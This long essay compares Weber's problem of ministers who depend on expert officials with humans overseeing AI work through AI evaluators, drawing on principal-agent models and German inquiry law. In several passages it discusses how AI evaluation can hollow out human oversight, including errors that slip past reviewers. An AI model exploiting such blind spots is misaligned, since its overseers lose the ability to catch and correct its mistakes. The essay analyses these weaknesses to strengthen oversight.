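# Political masters and expert officials: Weber's dilettante problem and what it teaches people who rely on AI evaluators

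## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

In most governments, the people with the right to decide a matter know less about it than the staff who advise them. Ministers move between portfolios and depend on officials who may have spent a career on one of them. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the problem its classic statement early in the twentieth century, when he compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. The word describes the master's position and isn't an insult, since even a fine surgeon who becomes pensions minister is a dilettante in pensions. Weber worried that officials might in practice make the decisions that formally belong to the minister.

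In the evening, a British minister takes home a red box of papers, many of them briefs. A brief, called a submission in Whitehall, is a document in which staff summarise a matter, set out options and recommend one to the person who must decide. According to *Making decisions in government*, a guide for ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, a typical brief also explains why the minister has to decide, gives the risks and benefits of the options, and leaves the evidence to annexes. Australia's defence department had a form for briefs in 2016, now public as Right to Know's *Ministerial Advice*. Beside each numbered recommendation, the minister chose between two responses, such as "Agreed / Not agreed" or "Noted / Please discuss", and then signed and dated the form below.

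Special advisers are political appointees who read briefs ahead of the minister. In the Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, one former adviser described 30 to 50 briefs a day, and another described "like 80 decisions to be made a night". Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told its officials to keep a brief's main discussion short enough to read in under five minutes, in instructions it published in reply to *Freedom of Information request 248/2011* (2011). At five minutes each, 30 briefs take two and a half hours and 80 take more than six and a half.

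Suppose a minister's box holds forty submissions tonight, and by midnight the minister has signed thirty-eight as recommended and sent two back with questions. Formally, the minister made thirty-eight decisions. But officials judged that each matter needed a decision this week, chose which options to write up, estimated the costs and named the option they preferred. The minister spent perhaps four minutes on each, so it is unclear whether the minister or the officials decided.

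### Principals, agents and two kinds of authority

Economists call the person on whose behalf a task is done the principal, and the person who does it the agent. A homeowner is the principal of the builder who puts in a new floor, and a minister is the principal of the official who writes a brief. There is usually an information asymmetry between them, which means that the agent knows things about the task, or about the agent's own conduct, that the principal does not. For example, the builder knows what is under the floorboards, and the official knows which option was dropped from the draft and why.

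Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drew on Weber to distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their company examples, shareholders have formal authority over a board but limited control of it, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions send up. The formal decision-maker is the person or body with the recognised right to decide, whether a minister, a legislature or an executive. How much real authority comes with that right is an open question in each case.

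An AI evaluator is an AI system that checks, criticises, scores or summarises work, often another AI's, for a human who then gives the verdict. For example, a programmer has one model write code and a second list the bugs, then reads the list and approves the code. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from two activities that people easily confuse with it. Evaluation is measuring something against a criterion, judgement is deciding which grounds matter, and authorisation is deciding whether those grounds are good enough to act on. A machine can correctly find that a proposal meets every item on a checklist even if nobody has asked whether the checklist is any good.

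### Four tests for being in charge

A signature does not show who had real authority over a decision. People have real authority to the extent that they set the question, can notice a bad answer, can get another answer, and can refuse without intolerable consequences. These are matters of degree, and a minister can do well on one and badly on the rest.

Setting the question means deciding both what reaches the minister and what choices come with it. In the Institute for Government guide on submissions, George Eustice, a former environment secretary, warned advisers against papers that offer three options when two make no sense and officials want the third. A minister given that list has no real choice. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues similarly that an AI tool that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority in a company, even where managers keep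 the formal sign-off. Ministers can defend themselves to some extent by controlling the diary. In *Ministers reflect on the civil service* (McAlary and Bryer, 2026), a study of interviews with former ministers, Philip Hammond, chancellor from 2016 to 2019, advised doing so at once, because otherwise civil servants "will fill it with rubbish".

Noticing a bad answer is harder, because the minister reads the paper that the official wrote. The DWP instructions warned that anything put in an annex instead of the main submission "probably will not be read". Martin Stanley, in *Submissions*, advises officials to phrase a recommendation so that the minister can just answer yes or no, and adds that the minister need only glance at the reasons if the advice sounds sensible and the issue is not too contentious. This is sound advice on serving a busy person, but it also lets through mistakes that sound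 sensible. To notice such a mistake, the minister needs some sign of trouble that the official did not supply, but does not need to know as much as the official.

The Institute for Government reminds ministers that they may always ask for more advice or more options, but a second request to the same department is likely to bring the same answer in different words. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* points out that a submission also serves to force a consensus within the department, and that most submissions have to pass through a "sign-off gauntlet" before they get near the minister's private office, the small group of officials who manage the minister's papers and diary. By then the dissenters have probably argued their case and lost. As work and pensions secretary, Iain Duncan Smith instead asked for a "red team" of outsiders to review Universal Credit, which merged several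 welfare benefits into one.

Michael Fallon, defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, gave the most positive account of refusing advice. He told the interviewers that when officials recommended A, with B as their second choice, and he chose C, "they would go off and do it". Others found that their refusals had no lasting effect. Baroness Warsi, a Foreign Office minister, laid out her priorities, heard "Yes, minister", and saw officials carry on with theirs. Delay is also a problem, because government work gets held up when ministers do not sign. Aghion and Tirole count urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority, because a superior in a hurry has no time to investigate. Fallon's account also leaves open where option C came from. A minister may overrule officials freely and still know only the alternatives those officials have mentioned.

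### Why agreement proves nothing by itself

A minister who signs everything may be well served by officials. *What Ministers Think of Their Civil Service Support* (Laughrin, 2011) includes a grateful account from Nick Harvey MP. Papers with the key points in two or three pages and the rest in appendices had helped "immensely", and a well-crafted summary was enough for a sound decision on some small issues. David Davis, who ran the department for leaving the European Union, saw "information control" in a similar format, in which a long paper sat beneath a two-page summary, a one-page summary and a private secretary's note. George Freeman, a science minister, felt that the private office was there to set his priorities rather than pass them on. Harvey describes a minister whom officials served well and Freeman one whom they had captured, but the papers the two ministers signed could have been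 identical.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who knows little about the options does best to accept the agent's proposal, because overruling it blindly risks something worse. Approving without review is therefore rational, whether or not the agent is a good one. The results depend on congruence, which is how often the option the agent prefers is also good for the principal. A principal who always approves does well when congruence is high and endorses a string of poor choices when it is low. A minister who studied the matter and could have overruled the officials, but happened to agree with them, also signs, and that signature looks the same as one given without review.

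The informative cases are those in which the adviser was wrong. Ministers rarely have a reliable list of these, but experimenters can make one. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people answered 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether a planned action was unsafe, all with known correct answers. In one arrangement the raters worked alone, and in another they saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, in random order, with a short reason for each but without the model's confidence. The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 61.7% with it. But on the questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People working alone corrected about 500 of the model's roughly 1,370 errors, while people with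 help corrected about 280. Overall accuracy hardly changed because help raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the questions the model got right.

The researchers caution that they compared conditions and did not isolate a causal effect. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the raters were relying on the adviser, and a supervisor who looked only at average accuracy would have missed it. Giving raters a list of answers to choose from did not help much either. On a set of questions about lying models, when the AI's top answer was wrong but the list also included a correct one, only 11% of the responses that picked from the list picked the correct answer.

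*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a much smaller exercise that points the same way. Four people rated a machine-learning conference submission on the basis of one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have converged because the critique was good, or because most of them looked at nothing else. Their agreement does not show which, and the sample of one paper and four readers is too small to tell.

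### Why it matters who decides

One can reasonably ask why anyone should object if the better-informed party really makes the decisions. If only good outcomes matter, a captured minister with excellent officials is a success. Philosophers call the general form of this view epistocracy, or rule by those who know. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) presents this version of the argument: political questions have true answers; only a few people know them; if such answers exist, those who know them should rule; so the few should rule.

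In *Democratic Authority*, the American political philosopher David Estlund (2007) grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to command. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy and answers it with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than the patient, yet the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In politics most people never consented to anyone's rule, so authority needs some other basis, and Estlund argues that every reasonable point of view must be able to accept it. Expertise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and they may do so even when the experts are real.

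For Estlund, the quality of decisions still matters. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when the jury was wrong, but it would not if trials were no more accurate than a coin toss. Authority comes from a procedure that people can accept and that also tends to get things right. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund allowed that the question about bosses can sometimes have a satisfactory answer.

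The philosopher Jason Brennan, on the opposing side, has a good reply, which Caplan relays in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan agrees that expertise is not sufficient reason for power over others, but argues that people who are ignorant or irrational about politics should not have that power either. Applied to the red box, this seems to mean that a minister who cannot follow the brief has no better claim to the final decision than the official who wrote it.

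For a minister, there are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, the official's expertise covers only part of the decision. An expert on pensions knows what a higher pension will cost, but that knowledge can't settle whether the money should go to pensioners or to schools. Second, voters can remove the minister. Tracey Crouch, a former sports minister, used to remind officials of this: "I'm the one that gets punished, not them." If the officials made the decision, voters are punishing someone who didn't, and the punishment will correct very little.

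The view that only outcomes matter has a difficulty too, because somebody has to know whether the outcomes were good. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets out a middle position from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, on which an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already had reason to do. People need to know the authority's track record but need not understand its reasoning. Raz confined this to cases in which people can still assess the record for themselves, so a defender of results also needs a principal who can notice a bad answer. Signing whatever a proven adviser recommends is sensible when results come quickly and in public. But if they take ten years to appear, or the adviser is also the one who reports them, the outcome view gives no basis for judging the adviser. It differs from Estlund's view mainly over whether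 it matters that the principal sets the question. Estlund's side holds that it does, even when the experts would have set it better.

### The overseer's position

A person who judges AI work through an AI evaluator is in much the same position as the minister. More work arrives than anyone can read, with a summary, a score and a recommendation attached, and the human decides whether to approve it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next AI model is safe, and increasingly write the safety assessment too, while humans judge the results as a funding body judges the results of a grant. All four tests apply here as well. Hill warns that pre-scored work can narrow the questions that reviewers think to ask. A second evaluator may not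 provide another answer, since in an experiment Hill cites, nine AI judges from seven model families supplied about as much information as two independent votes. Where reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to object, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight". A bad answer may also be harder for the overseer to notice than for the minister. Developers train AI agents on human approval, so, Bowkis and colleagues argue, the surviving mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. People who draft for ministers also learn what gets signed. One former special adviser admitted to being "quite lazy at the end" and simply recalling what the minister had said to a similar paper three months before.

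## Weber's Germany: officials, monarch and parliament

Weber attributed the political master's weakness to officials knowing things the master does not. He made this argument in a long chapter on bureaucracy, part of the posthumous *Economy and Society*, and in an essay on parliament and government. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) dates the chapter to the years from 1910 to 1914 and notes that he left it unfinished. He wrote the essay in 1917 and 1918 as political advocacy. He wanted the Reichstag, the elected national parliament, to gain control over career officials who, in his view, had governed badly since Bismarck left the chancellorship in 1890. The chapter mainly describes the problem, and the essay proposes remedies.

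### Two kinds of knowledge and the official secret

In the essay, collected in *Political Writings*, Weber traces officials' power to two kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge comes from specialist training, and outsiders can have it too. Official information consists of the concrete facts of a matter, which reach only people inside the administration. Suppose a ministry is planning a railway. An outside engineer can check the design of a bridge, but only the ministry knows what its surveyors reported, which contractor complained and what the treasury wrote back. Without those facts, even a competent engineer may check the wrong thing.

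Officials protect this information by declaring it secret. Weber (1946) writes in *From Max Weber*, an English selection that includes the bureaucracy chapter, that the "official secret" is an invention of bureaucracy and that officials defend nothing else so fanatically. He accepted secrecy where a state faces a hostile power or a firm faces a competitor, and he thought diplomacy and military planning needed a good deal of it, but he complained that officials extended it far beyond such cases. Prussia's official statistics generally included only figures that could not harm the bureaucracy's intentions, and the Persian shah's treasury officials used a secret script.

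Weber concluded that a ruler who faces trained officials is like a "'dilettante' who stands opposite the 'expert'". He meant this to hold under every kind of constitution, whether the ruler is a people that can hold referendums, a parliament that can vote ministers out, an elected president or a hereditary king. These rulers differ greatly in their power to command and dismiss, but none of them learns what is in the files just by having that power.

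### Kings, tsars and businesses

Weber's best-known example is Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia as an absolute monarch from 1740 to 1786. Frederick issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and they came to nothing because, Weber writes, the official mechanism "simply ignored them as the occasional ideas of a dilettante". He gives the story one sentence and no source. A page later he observes that a monarch can easily replace awkward officials, since others are always waiting for promotion, and that only officials from a socially influential stratum can block the ruler's will for good. Prussia's landowning nobility was such a stratum, and it lived partly off serf labour. So the decrees may have failed more because the nobles stood to lose by them than because Frederick knew little about administration.

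The Russian tsar could seldom achieve anything lasting that displeased his officials. His ministries fought one another and sent him many long memoranda that he lacked the knowledge to judge.

From cases like these, Weber concluded that an absolute monarch is in a sense weaker against experts than any other political head, because he depends on the officials alone for information. A constitutional king hears other people criticise the officials more or less in public, so he can often control them better, at least when he agrees with an important part of the governed. On the four tests, the absolute monarch has the strongest right to refuse and the poorest chance of noticing a bad answer. Constitutional government also had a drawback for kings, because everything now passed through a prime minister before it reached them. Emperor Wilhelm II attacked this principle in his quarrel with Bismarck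 and soon had to back down.

Officials prefer a poorly informed parliament because it has little power over them. Weber reports that Bismarck would never have given the Reichstag the right to investigate, and that he proposed a national economic council of interest groups as a weapon against it.

Weber saw one field, the economy, in which outsiders knew more than officials. He explained this mainly by the consequences of mistakes rather than by training. A mistake in official statistics has no direct economic consequences for the official who made it, whereas a mistake in a firm's calculations costs the firm money and can put it out of business. Businesses therefore take more care over the facts, and they also hide their secrets better than public offices do. Weber thought this was why state measures in the economy so often went wrong.

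### Councils that set expert against expert

Rulers noticed the problem early and looked for ways to use experts without giving up power to them. Many, especially under the early absolute monarchies, surrounded themselves with what Weber calls collegiate bodies, standing councils of specialists such as the French Conseil d'État. In the fully developed form, the ruler chaired the council, at least in theory. The responsible experts submitted papers, the other members voted and gave reasons, the council passed a resolution, and the ruler approved or rejected it by edict. Weber writes that the ruler thus "keeps one expert in check by others". The procedure was cumbersome, but it gave the ruler a fuller picture and some assurance that nobody was steering the decision.

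Rivalry among experts helped the king in council but left the tsar helpless. Weber does not compare the two cases, but the difference was probably procedural. Council members responded to the same papers in front of each other and had to give reasons, so an objection from one of them alerted the ruler to a point he should examine. The tsar received separate memoranda from ministries that were fighting over jurisdiction, and nobody made them answer each other's points. American presidents later had the same difficulty when they experimented with rival advisers.

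Frederick William I of Prussia, Frederick the Great's father, had considerable influence on the administration even though he almost never sat with his ministers. He had them submit papers, wrote his decisions in the margins and consulted a few servants attached to him personally. This group, known as the cabinet, resembled a modern minister's private office, and the departments hated it. Weber describes such cabinets as a kind of fortress in which rulers took refuge from expert knowledge.

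The councils disappeared because they were slow. Better communications and more technical administration required quick, unambiguous decisions, and rulers came to value unified leadership over thorough preparation. According to Weber, this change came as soon as parliaments developed, usually along with more criticism from outside. Single ministers replaced the councils. A minister who heads a department alone has no colleague whose job is to dispute the department's papers, so any dispute has to come from elsewhere.

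### Why parliament needed to see the files

The Reichstag of Weber's day could criticise, complain and amend bills, which he called negative politics, but it could not compel an official to explain anything. In his essay, Weber proposed giving parliament a right of inquiry so that it could learn the facts without depending on officials' good will. To deal with officials' technical knowledge, a parliamentary committee would cross-examine experts under oath and summon the officials responsible. To get at official information, it would need access to files, inspections on the spot and, in extreme cases, sworn witnesses. Weber argued that a parliament without these rights is condemned to ignorance as well as amateurism.

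Weber did not expect parliamentary committees to use their right of inquiry very often, or to produce long volumes of findings. He wanted it to be a "rod of chastisement" whose existence would make the heads of departments explain themselves before anyone had to use it. He thought the British Parliament had achieved its best results this way.

Weber also wanted committees because they train politicians. He claimed that no significant English parliamentary leader had risen without working in committees and learning the business of a series of departments. German ministers mostly came up through the civil service, so many were already experts, and he thought this had been a disaster. Officials pride themselves on carrying out instructions faithfully whether or not they agree with them, but a politician has to fight for a policy and recruit allies for it. Weber wrote that setting political goals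 "is not a matter of expertise", and he thought it quite proper that a permanent official should know the department's business better than the minister. He wanted someone other than the officials to choose the goals and to be able to find out what happened to them.

The most original part of the proposal was to let a minority of deputies force an inquiry. A majority that supports the government has every reason not to investigate it, or to make sure that the investigation finds nothing. Weber suggested a minority of, say, a hundred deputies, about a quarter of the Reichstag's 397, and wanted it to have the right to ask questions and submit its own report.

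### From the Weimar constitution to the ruling of 2002

Germany adopted the idea in the Weimar constitution of 1919. Article 34 let one fifth of the members demand an inquiry and insist that the committee hear particular evidence (Röben 2002, *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*). The Basic Law, West Germany's constitution of 1949, raised the threshold to one quarter in Article 44, because its drafters thought that radical parties had abused the right in the Weimar years. Its text also left out the minority's power to insist on evidence, although a right to start an inquiry is of little use if the majority can decide whom the committee hears.

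The Constitutional Court dealt with this on 8 April 2002. After Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats lost power, the new majority of Social Democrats and Greens set up a committee to investigate party financing, including unreported donations. Christian Democrats on the committee asked it to look at the Social Democrats' property and publishing interests as well, and the majority voted the requests down. The judges held that a minority large enough to force an inquiry keeps its rights throughout the proceedings, even if the majority started the inquiry and the minority voted against it. Otherwise the opposition would have to set up a second committee on the same subject. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *CDU/CSU parliamentary group partially successful in the proceedings* (2002), a summary of the judgment, the majority must grant the minority's requests for evidence unless they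 fall outside the committee's mandate, break the law, serve only to delay matters or are otherwise plainly abusive. The majority must also give reasons for a refusal other than its greater number of votes.

The opposition won only part of its case. The judges found that the majority had violated its rights by rejecting requests for evidence on four issues about the Social Democrats' assets, and that the committee had given no adequate reason for not questioning the finance minister, Hans Eichel. But Chancellor Gerhard Schröder did not have to appear, because the request for his testimony had procedural defects. The Court also let the committee decide which of the wrongly refused evidence it would still hear, with an election due that September.

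The detailed rules are in the Bundestag's *Committees of Inquiry Act* (2001). If the committee rejects evidence that a quarter of its members want, those members can take the matter to a judge. A ministry must hand over its files with a declaration that they are complete, and a minister who refuses must explain why in writing. Witnesses who refuse to testify without lawful reason risk a penalty of up to €10,000 and up to six months in custody. A quarter of the committee can also force the appointment of a special investigator, who has assistants, works through the material for up to six months and reports to the whole committee. The investigator and assistants give parliament some counter-staff, experts who answer to the formal decision-maker and not to the body they examine. One weak point is that the ministry both selects the files and certifies that nothing is missing. Outside inspectors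 of AI companies depend on the companies in much the same way.

### What an inquiry cannot reach

Weber exempted some matters, including industrial and military secrets and foreign policy still under discussion, and would have left them to a small confidential committee. Current law has similar limits. The government may withhold files if it believes that disclosing them would harm the country or seriously impede public functions, according to the Bundestag's page *Committees of inquiry*. The Constitutional Court has limited the government's privilege to matters still in progress, Röben reports, so a committee can generally study a decision only after ministers have made it.

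Classification can also hinder parliamentary oversight. *Enclosing Executive Secrecy* (Riese, 2021) describes how the transport minister Andreas Scheuer eventually let deputies read his motorway toll contracts in parliament's secret reading room. Months later, amid a scandal over costly terms and secret meetings, his officials took the papers back and reclassified them at a higher level. Parliament did set up a committee of inquiry into the affair.

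The threshold of a quarter is itself an obstacle. When the pandemic began in 2020, Jens Spahn's health ministry bought about 5.8 billion masks, according to a Federal Audit Office employee quoted by DW, the German international broadcaster. DW says a report commissioned by Spahn's successor concluded that Spahn had done so "against the advice of his specialized departments". Suppliers' lawsuits could cost the state some €2.3 billion. Spahn defends his actions but concedes that he should have done some things differently.

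In the 630-member Bundestag elected in 2025, an inquiry needs 158 votes. The Greens and the Left were about nine short when they began to collect signatures, according to Particle.news' *Greens and Left Launch Confidential Push for Bundestag Mask Inquiry*, and they had ruled out relying on votes from the far-right AfD. Parliament had meanwhile set up a study commission of deputies and outside experts on the whole pandemic. Hendrik Hoppenstedt, a Christian Democrat, opposed a separate inquiry into the masks, arguing that such committees are arenas for contention, as osna.fm's *Germany Investigates Pandemic Chaos* reports. He has a point, since the majority and the opposition usually write separate findings. But Weber wanted the opposition to be able to open inquiries because it has a motive to investigate.

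The German right of inquiry does well on some of the four tests and badly on others. The minority sets the question, because the majority may not change the subject of an inquiry without the minority's consent. Files and sworn witnesses help deputies notice a bad answer, and the special investigator can supply a second answer. But a committee of inquiry cannot overrule anybody. The Bundestag itself considers the effect of the public hearings on opinion more important than the final report. To reverse a decision, the Bundestag must use its ordinary powers, which the government's majority controls.

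### Does "always" hold?

English readers have two versions of Weber's claim. In the 1946 translation, a fully developed bureaucracy's power position is "always overtowering" under normal conditions. In the version that Roth and Wittich edited in 1968, part of which appears in *Theoretical Genealogies*, that position is always great but only normally overtowering, while the master "always finds himself" a dilettante. This wording is easier to defend because it makes the gap in knowledge universal but lets the officials' power vary. Sager and Rosser also caution that Weber's bureaucracy is an ideal type, a deliberately sharpened model to compare real governments against, not a description of any of them.

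Even the claim about knowledge has exceptions in Weber's writing. Eugen Richter, a Reichstag deputy, knew the budget so well that he could trace the war minister's spending "down to the last canteen", and war ministry officials told Weber how much they admired this, though it annoyed them. Richter had no right of inquiry and gained his knowledge by working extraordinarily hard on one subject. Few ministers stay in one post long enough to do the same. Weber also thought that such work helped keep officials honest but did not make anyone a leader.

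Weber also distinguished superior knowledge from power. If being indispensable made people powerful, he argued, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. He left open whether bureaucracies were gaining power as they spread. Trained officials will work for almost anyone who controls the top posts, including an enemy who has occupied the country. Bismarck spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and when he resigned he was surprised that they carried on calmly without him. This is consistent with the dilettante argument, because officials can obey every order and still determine which facts and options reach the person giving the orders. Their knowledge gives them power when they want something different from their master and the master has no other way to learn the facts.

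Spahn's departments presumably knew more about procurement than he did, and they advised against buying the masks, yet he got them. Frederick had far more formal authority, but his decrees against serfdom achieved nothing. The kind of order probably explains much of the difference. A minister can buy masks by having someone sign contracts, but ending serfdom needed years of cooperation from officials and landowners across the country. The same distinction may explain why Michael Fallon found that officials would carry out his option C, while Baroness Warsi saw hers pursue their own priorities.

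### Friedrich and Finer on what keeps officials responsible

An inquiry covers only a small part of what officials do, so much depends on how they behave when nobody is checking. Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, thought they could be trusted further than Weber's remedies imply. In *Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility* (1940), Friedrich argued that officials unavoidably make policy as they carry it out, and that legislators cannot foresee or supervise most of these choices. He thought a good official stays responsible partly through sensitivity to public feeling and partly through professional standards. Other experts can tell when an official has disregarded established knowledge in their field, and an official who cares about their opinion will try not to.

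The British political scientist Herman Finer replied in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* (1941). He distinguished being accountable to someone for something from feeling a sense of duty, and held that only accountability to an outside body could support a democracy. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as is technically feasible, and to be able to correct and dismiss them. He did not despise professional conscience, but he thought it could not replace political control, because he expected it to be strong where that control was strict and to decay where it was lax.

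They disagreed partly about what outsiders can achieve, and on that point Friedrich had the stronger argument. A legislature that tried to settle every detail would need to know what the officials know. But professional standards only help with questions the profession has an answer to, and whether pensioners should get the money is not one of them. Like the railway engineer, colleagues outside the ministry also cannot judge work they never see.

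Weber's position falls between Friedrich's and Finer's. He came from a family of officials and wrote that officialdom had brilliantly passed every test of duty and objectivity in its specialised tasks. He still wanted parliament to have the right of inquiry, because he thought the same officials had failed whenever they dealt with political questions. Spahn's purchases are a difficult case for anyone who would rely on a single safeguard. According to the later report, the officials advised against the deal, as Friedrich would have hoped. The minister overruled them, which Finer's theory entitles an elected politician to do, provided he answers for it afterwards.

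## Principal-agent models of expert advisers, with worked numbers

From the late 1960s, economists and political scientists built models of the situation Weber had described. They specified what each side wants, what each side knows and who moves first, then worked out what both would do if they pursued their aims consistently. The numbers in these models are more exact than anything in a real ministry, so the direction of an effect matters more than its size. But the arithmetic makes it easy to see which assumption gives the adviser control.

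### A bureau that makes the only offer

Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) made two assumptions about government bureaus, and his influential 1971 book built on them. The first is that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all tend to grow with it. Niskanen thought this a fair approximation even for officials who mainly want to make changes in the public interest. The second is that a bureau offers a whole programme for a whole budget, rather than selling its services one at a time, and its sponsor, usually a legislature, can take the offer or leave it. The book also assumes that only the bureau knows its true costs.

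Suppose a legislature pays for road inspections that cost 60 each. The first is worth about 100 to the legislature and each further one is worth 1 less than the one before, so Q inspections are worth 100Q − Q²/2 in total. The legislature would like to stop at 40, where the next inspection is worth what it costs. Those 40 are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, a net gain of 800.

The bureau offers 80 inspections for 4,800 instead. The legislature values 80 inspections at exactly 4,800, so it gains nothing by either accepting or refusing. In general, the bureau obtains 2(a − c)/b units, where a is the value of the first unit, c is the cost of each unit and b is the rate at which the value of additional units falls. This is twice what the sponsor would have chosen, as long as the unit cost is constant and not too low.

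This bureau carries out 80 inspections at 60 each, the lowest possible cost, so an auditor would find nothing wrong, but 40 of them should not have happened. If the cost per inspection fell to 30, the bureau would also waste money. It would offer 100 inspections, the point at which another one is worth nothing, for a budget of 5,000, although they need cost only 3,000. Niskanen warned analysts not to expect officials to help find the difference, because officials in that position have no reason to reveal their minimum costs or even to work them out.

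The obvious criticism is that legislatures can refuse such offers. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge the sponsor the most it would pay for each successive unit (perfect price discrimination). A sponsor that can choose to buy only 40 units at the quoted price is in a much better position.

### Sponsors that set the terms

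Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, kept Niskanen's curves and his budget-maximizing official but gave the legislature an active role. In their model, a committee buys services at a price per unit, and the result depends on which side must reveal its terms first. The committee can announce how much it would buy at each price and then ask what the service costs, or it can withhold that information and make the bureau commit to how much it would supply at each price. The results for the road inspections are as follows.

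| Arrangement | Cost 60: inspections | Cost 60: sponsor's gain | Cost 30: inspections | Cost 30: sponsor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's take-it-or-leave-it offer | 80 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Committee reveals its demand | 40 | 800 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Committee hides its demand | 40 | 800 | 70 | 2,450 |

At a cost of 60 per inspection, the legislature gets its best result if it can choose the quantity, whether or not it hides its demand. Hiding demand matters when the cost is lower, for example 30. A bureau that knows the committee will buy 100 − p inspections at price p gets its largest budget by claiming that they cost 50 each. The committee believes the claim and buys 50, when it would have bought 70 at the true cost. A budget-maximising bureau can therefore make government too small, whereas Niskanen complained that such bureaus make it too large. If the bureau does not know the demand,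 a false claim might lose it orders. Its best course is then to offer as many inspections as each price will cover, and that schedule reveals the true cost.

Miller and Moe acknowledged limits to this. A committee's decisions gradually reveal its demand, much as a minister's drafters learn what the minister will sign. The members who volunteer to oversee a bureau may also want far more of its services than their colleagues do. If a committee reveals its demand and is lopsided enough in this way, Miller and Moe's model produces exactly Niskanen's quantities. They blamed the legislature for that result, since it chooses its own committees.

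The committee must also know what the bureau wants. Miller and Moe thought this was usually plain, since bureaucrats want budgets and contractors want profits. The difference matters because a contractor in the bureau's position would report the cost of the last unit rather than the average cost, and where costs rise with output the committee would buy too little.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disputed that officials want big budgets. In his model of "bureau-shaping", developed in the 1980s and published as a book in 1991, the benefits of a larger budget are spread over the whole bureau. Senior officials, who have the most influence on policy, gain little from extra junior staff and have more things that can go wrong. They would rather run a small elite office close to ministers, with interesting work, and push large routine operations out to agencies and contractors.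 Britain's Next Steps programme, which separated the delivery of services from policy advice, fits this pattern. Such an official would gladly hand all the road inspections to a contractor and keep the half-dozen people who write inspection policy. A legislature worried about growing budgets might be pleased to see this one shrink, even though the officials had kept the work that shapes its choices.

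### What a biased adviser can convey

Most officials who face a minister give advice rather than carry out inspections. The standard model of such advice comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A better-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Sending a report does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot check it, which is why economists call this cheap talk.

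Suppose the right level of spending on a programme lies between 0 and 1. The official knows this level, but the minister knows only that every level in that range is equally likely. The minister wants spending at the right level, the official wants it 0.1 higher, and both know this. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between actual spending and the level they want.

Exact reports cannot work here. If the minister believed them, the official would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The minister would learn to subtract 0.1, the official would then report 0.7, and so on until the reports were uninformative. But a vague report can be believable. Suppose the official can say only "low", for values below some boundary t, or "high", for values above it. On hearing "low", the minister spends the average of the low range, t/2, and on hearing "high", the average of the high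 range, (1 + t)/2. Both reports are honest if an official at exactly the boundary does not care which to send. That official wants the minister to spend t + 0.1, so t + 0.1 must be halfway between the minister's two responses. Solving gives t = 1/2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3.

So the official can credibly report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the minister spends 0.15 after the first report and 0.65 after the second. If the true value is 0.25, the official wants 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so truthfully reports "below 0.3". An arrangement with three messages would break down. As the bias grows, the boundary falls. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, and the minister learns nothing, however much the official knows.

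Smaller biases allow more messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of the honesty of language models, tabulates the exact solutions, which have four messages at a bias of 0.04 and seven at 0.01. The messages cover very uneven ranges, and at 0.01 the lowest covers only 0.023 of the scale while the highest covers 0.263. An adviser who always wants more spending can therefore be believed in detail when reporting that little is needed, but only vaguely when reporting that a lot is.

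With no advice, the minister's average squared error in spending is 1/12, or 0.083. With the two messages it falls to 0.031. If the minister let the official decide, spending would always be 0.1 too high, a squared error of 0.01, so delegating works better than deciding on the official's advice. This remains true until the bias reaches about 0.29, by which point the advice is already worthless. The economist Wouter Dessein worked this out in 2002, and Park cites his result as the reason that delegation is safe only when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Ministers who insist on making every decision may therefore get worse advice from their officials.

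The model's main weakness as an account of government is that it gives the minister no way to check what the official says. Weber's right of inquiry exists to make such statements verifiable, through files and sworn witnesses. The model also assumes that the official already has all the knowledge. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, had the adviser choose what to find out and spend resources to learn it, and found that the adviser then passes on everything learned. Intuitively, the adviser has no reason to spend resources on detail that will be of no use. In that case the minister should worry more about what the department never looked into than about what it left out of the brief.

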